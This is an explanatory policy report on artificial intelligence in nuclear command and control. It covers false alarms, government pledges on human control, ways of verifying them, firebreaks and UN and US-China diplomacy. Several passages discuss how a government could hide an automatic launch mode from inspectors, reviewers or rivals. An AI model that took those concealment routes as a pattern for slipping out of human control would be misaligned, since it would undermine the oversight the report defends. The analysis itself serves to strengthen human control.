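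Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that in every known system the leader decides and a chain of people passes on the order. He knows of no serious proposal to give the launch decision to a computer. AI is more likely to enter at the first three steps. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that the head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. It is unclear from this account whether software assesses warnings.

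Lin imagines a chain in which software does everything up to step 3 without people and then gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader still gives the order, so a person is in the loop, but the leader has only the information the software supplied.

Two false alarms show what could go wrong. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI working only from that data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Someone had to look beyond the data to recognise the mistake. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, as the Irregular Warfare Center recounts. Petrov's decision came at step 2. If software had been doing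 his job, a Soviet leader could still have made the final decision, but after receiving a warning of attack.

A confidence figure could make this worse. Suppose warning software raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real surprise attack on any day is one in a million. Over ten million days, the software would raise about 1,000 false alarms and there would be about ten real attacks, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real, even though the software was right on 99.99 percent of days. An attack is more likely during a crisis, but nobody knows by how much. There have also been too few nuclear crises to train such software well, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For the same reason, nobody could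 measure the software's error rate in a crisis.

Software can also narrow the choice at step 3. If it offers a president three kinds of strike but not the option to wait ten minutes, the president can still choose freely, but only from a list that may omit the best response. Short warning times make such software tempting. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead.

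### What each government has promised

The Arms Control Association has collected the main statements. Read literally, they cover different parts of the chain:

| Statement | Key words | Steps clearly covered | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Order | Who assesses the warning |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Order, release and any critical earlier action | Which actions are critical |
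| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Order | Everything before and after it |
| US Congress, act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Release, after a presidential order | Everything before the order |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Release | Which systems are relevant |
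| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Order, release and some part of steps 1 to 3 | How much of steps 1 to 3 |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | None by name, though leaders keep "strict oversight" | What the decisive role is |
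| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Order | Whether "decisions" include assessing a warning |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Order | What "meaningful" requires |

The August 2022 and November 2024 wordings differ most. Lin's automated chain would satisfy the 2024 statement, because a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It would break the 2022 commitment if assessing a warning counts as an action "critical to informing" that decision. Few actions seem more critical, but Su and colleagues found that states have not yet specified which actions they mean. A government could therefore argue that its warning software is only an aid.

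The American wording has also changed. In October 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report omits those words, so the promise is of a human in the loop "for informing and executing" them. An officer who reads the software's conclusion aloud to the president might satisfy the newer version. The change may be only editorial, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming existing policy. But anyone checking compliance would need to know which version applied.

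The word "political" in the British statement matters for a system like Perimeter, because a few officers deciding in a bunker would count as human control under the US-China wording but hardly as political control. Under China's text, people must take "ultimate responsibility", which a leader could do after relying on software for everything else. Pakistan supports "meaningful" human control, a term that Russia opposes in international agreements because international law doesn't define it. France's 2026 report refers to the 2022 commitment. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

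India's position has narrowed slightly. At the UN in October 2026, its delegate said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India's earlier statement covered decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons, which could include putting missiles on alert.

### What a state could show a rival

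Lin considers any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable" because, as with drone software, satellites cannot see the AI and its owner can easily disguise its purpose. He advises governments to restrain themselves rather than rely on such agreements, and to prefer uses of AI in which mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and the rest of the system still works if the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets all three conditions, but assessing a warning during a crisis fails at least the first two.

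Su and colleagues are less categorical, but they also offer no way to verify the pledges. They expect states to do much of the practical regulation internally because the systems are so sensitive, and they want governments to start with modest steps that could later support firmer rules. None of the measures below would prove that a person makes the launch decision. They differ in what they would reveal to a rival and in how hard they would make it for a government to hide an automatic mode.

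Agreeing on common definitions would expose the least about each country's systems. Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. A joint promise about "command systems" would therefore cover different equipment in the two countries. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests a minimum that negotiators could start from, which is that decision-makers must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. No definition would prevent a country from keeping a hidden automatic mode, but officials who knew about it could no longer convince themselves that it was allowed.

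In a national fail-safe review, a government examines how its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized launch could fail. The United States carried out one in 2022. The European Leadership Network recommends that reviewers check whether someone could corrupt the warning data and whether people can still interrupt automated steps, then repeat the review as the technology changes. A rival would learn little more than that the review had taken place. Reviewers might well find an automatic path that nobody intended, for example because an upgrade had connected two networks. If the government had built the path on purpose, it could keep the reviewers away from it or order them to stay silent.

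A state could also publish a description of where automation stops. For example, software might combine radar and satellite data, but two officers would have to judge separately whether an attack is under way. India has already disclosed that only a political council can authorize nuclear use, with advice from an executive council. An enemy who knew that two officers had to agree would want to find and kill them, so the description should leave out locations and communications. Publishing it would not reveal the hidden mode either, although legislators could compare the description with budgets and orders. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts and for independent audits, but does not say who would carry out the audits or what the auditors could see.

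Observed exercises would provide better evidence about people. Foreign officers could watch a command staff receive a simulated warning, assess it and pass on an order. In a harder test, organizers could recreate the 1979 mistake by feeding in a realistic false attack to see whether the staff rejected it. But the visitors would learn how quickly the staff work and which sensor readings convince them, which would help a rival fake or conceal an attack. The hosts could also switch off an automatic mode for the day. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls exercises crucial but insufficient. He argues that no current simulation can capture the whole American command system in a real crisis, so even a government testing itself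 would be left with doubts.

Expert visits have a partial precedent. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers watched shared missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado, in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. They worked in a centre separate from the real command post. Such a visit can help both sides dismiss a particular alarm, but it does not show how a launch order is made. Visitors to a real command post would learn its layout and perhaps its weak points, but they could not tell from watching people at consoles what the software would do if those people were dead.

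### Firebreaks

A firebreak is a barrier that prevents an automated process from leading to a launch without a person's approval. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are jointly studying such barriers. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, specialists will first draw up a list of specific measures and use tabletop exercises to assess how they would work in the United States. Experts on other nuclear powers will then consider whether the measures would work elsewhere.

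Kimball says, for example, that AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that AI-assisted software should not select targets for nuclear war plans. Under the first rule, the warning computer could display "attack likely", but an officer would have to read it and a leader would have to send any order through separate equipment. A fault or an intruder in the warning computer could then mislead people but could not launch a weapon. The second rule protects step 3, which most of the official statements don't clearly cover.

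To show a rival this separation, a state would have to let inspectors trace cables and radio links through its most sensitive buildings. The inspectors would learn how orders travel, and they could still miss a concealed connection. A state could also build an automatic mode that depends on one link near the top of the chain of command, without connecting the computer to the missiles or removing people from the launch consoles. The United States controls its 400 silo-based missiles from 45 underground launch centres, where crews follow the two-person rule. If a computer further up the chain could send a correctly coded order, those crews would turn their keys believing that the president had sent it.

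Firebreaks therefore protect much better against accidents than against deliberate cheating. A government that wants to avoid an accidental war benefits from installing them even if no rival ever sees them.

A narrower ban might be easier to check, because it would cover vehicles that other states could at least photograph and count. Su and colleagues suggest prohibiting autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as uncrewed submarines that carry warheads and steer themselves. They believe none is in operation yet, though Russia is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. The ban might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a state could relabel its nuclear vehicles as conventional. But a state could obey the ban and still automate the order to launch its ordinary nuclear missiles.

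### Checking how long a launch takes

Inspectors could check a missile's readiness more easily than the software that commands it. Suppose a country stores its warheads 20 kilometres from its missiles, and crews need six hours to fit them. The software might still have a hidden automatic launch mode, but it could not launch a nuclear attack with those missiles until crews had moved and fitted the warheads. Satellites or inspectors might notice the warheads being moved.

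The main objection to keeping warheads off missiles is that a rival would learn that the missiles weren't ready, and might be tempted to attack before they were. In a crisis, both sides might also race to fit their warheads. Inspecting warheads would raise secrecy problems, and inspectors could not check submarines at sea without revealing the submarines' locations. Some states may be moving towards keeping warheads fitted. Su and colleagues report that India is putting some missiles in sealed canisters, which allow it to keep warheads fitted to mobile missiles.

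Lower readiness would also weaken the reason for automating step 2. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles. The European Leadership Network recommends lower readiness because it gives leaders more time to find out whether a warning is false. Of all these measures, lowering readiness would do the most to limit a hidden automatic mode, but it is also the one that nuclear powers with exposed missiles have the strongest military reasons to refuse.

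### Votes and talks since 2025

The UN General Assembly has tried to make the promises more uniform. A resolution on AI in nuclear command passed its disarmament committee on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

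The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they implement those policies. It is not binding and does not call for inspections.

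The opponents voted against the text without saying that they wanted machines to decide. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command. Pakistan argued that it did not account for differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose about them. The three Western governments had already made a similarly broad promise in 2022, so their votes suggest they are more comfortable with wording they control than with a standard set by others.

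Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration on 16 July 2026. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for fail-safe reviews and longer decision times. A treaty would have to replace "reckless" with a more precise term, because no government will call its own system reckless. The European Leadership Network expects negotiations to take time and suggests starting with voluntary exchanges modelled on the Vienna Document. States could share their principles for human control and give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. The network adds that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which oversees the Vienna Document, should not ask states to disclose sensitive nuclear systems.

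The United States and China have gone further in talking to each other, though not in verification. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, and treats both as confidence-building measures. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the two sides expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

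After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only of ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

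Bessent's wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is weaker on human control than the 2024 statement. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and the phrase describes the AI as making the decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

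The incident channel may be more useful than the promise. If American radars showed 50 Chinese missiles, a Chinese officer could call to say that nobody had launched anything. The Americans could not verify that claim in the few minutes available, but the call might persuade them to check their sensors again, provided software had not already sent the launch order.

### Whether unverified pledges help

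The best argument for the pledges is that most leaders have their own reasons to keep them. A leader who let a computer order a launch would give up their most important decision and risk war over a software fault. Su and colleagues report that Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use them was "currently impractical". Armies have a much stronger motive to remove drone operators than leaders have to automate nuclear launch.

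A public pledge can also affect decisions inside a government. An official who receives a proposal to automate part of the chain can ask whether it is compatible with the pledge, and legislators can demand an answer. The US Congress has already put its version of the principle into law. RSIS thinks the UN resolution, though not binding, similarly gives future talks an agreed point of reference.

Su and colleagues quote experts who say that, without benchmarks and a framework for governing AI, pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Officials from some states without nuclear weapons object that a promise that humans will decide may make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI because of such doubts when it was seeking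 support for the declaration.

The critics' first objection seems stronger, because the pledges are firmest about the launch order, which governments have the least reason to automate, and vaguest about warning assessment and response options, where a leader with a few minutes to decide has the most reason to want a machine's help. A government could make its pledge more specific by stating who assesses a warning and what evidence that person has besides the software's conclusion. Rivals could not verify the statement, but if it were false, many more people inside the command system would have to keep the secret than with a vague promise about "human control".
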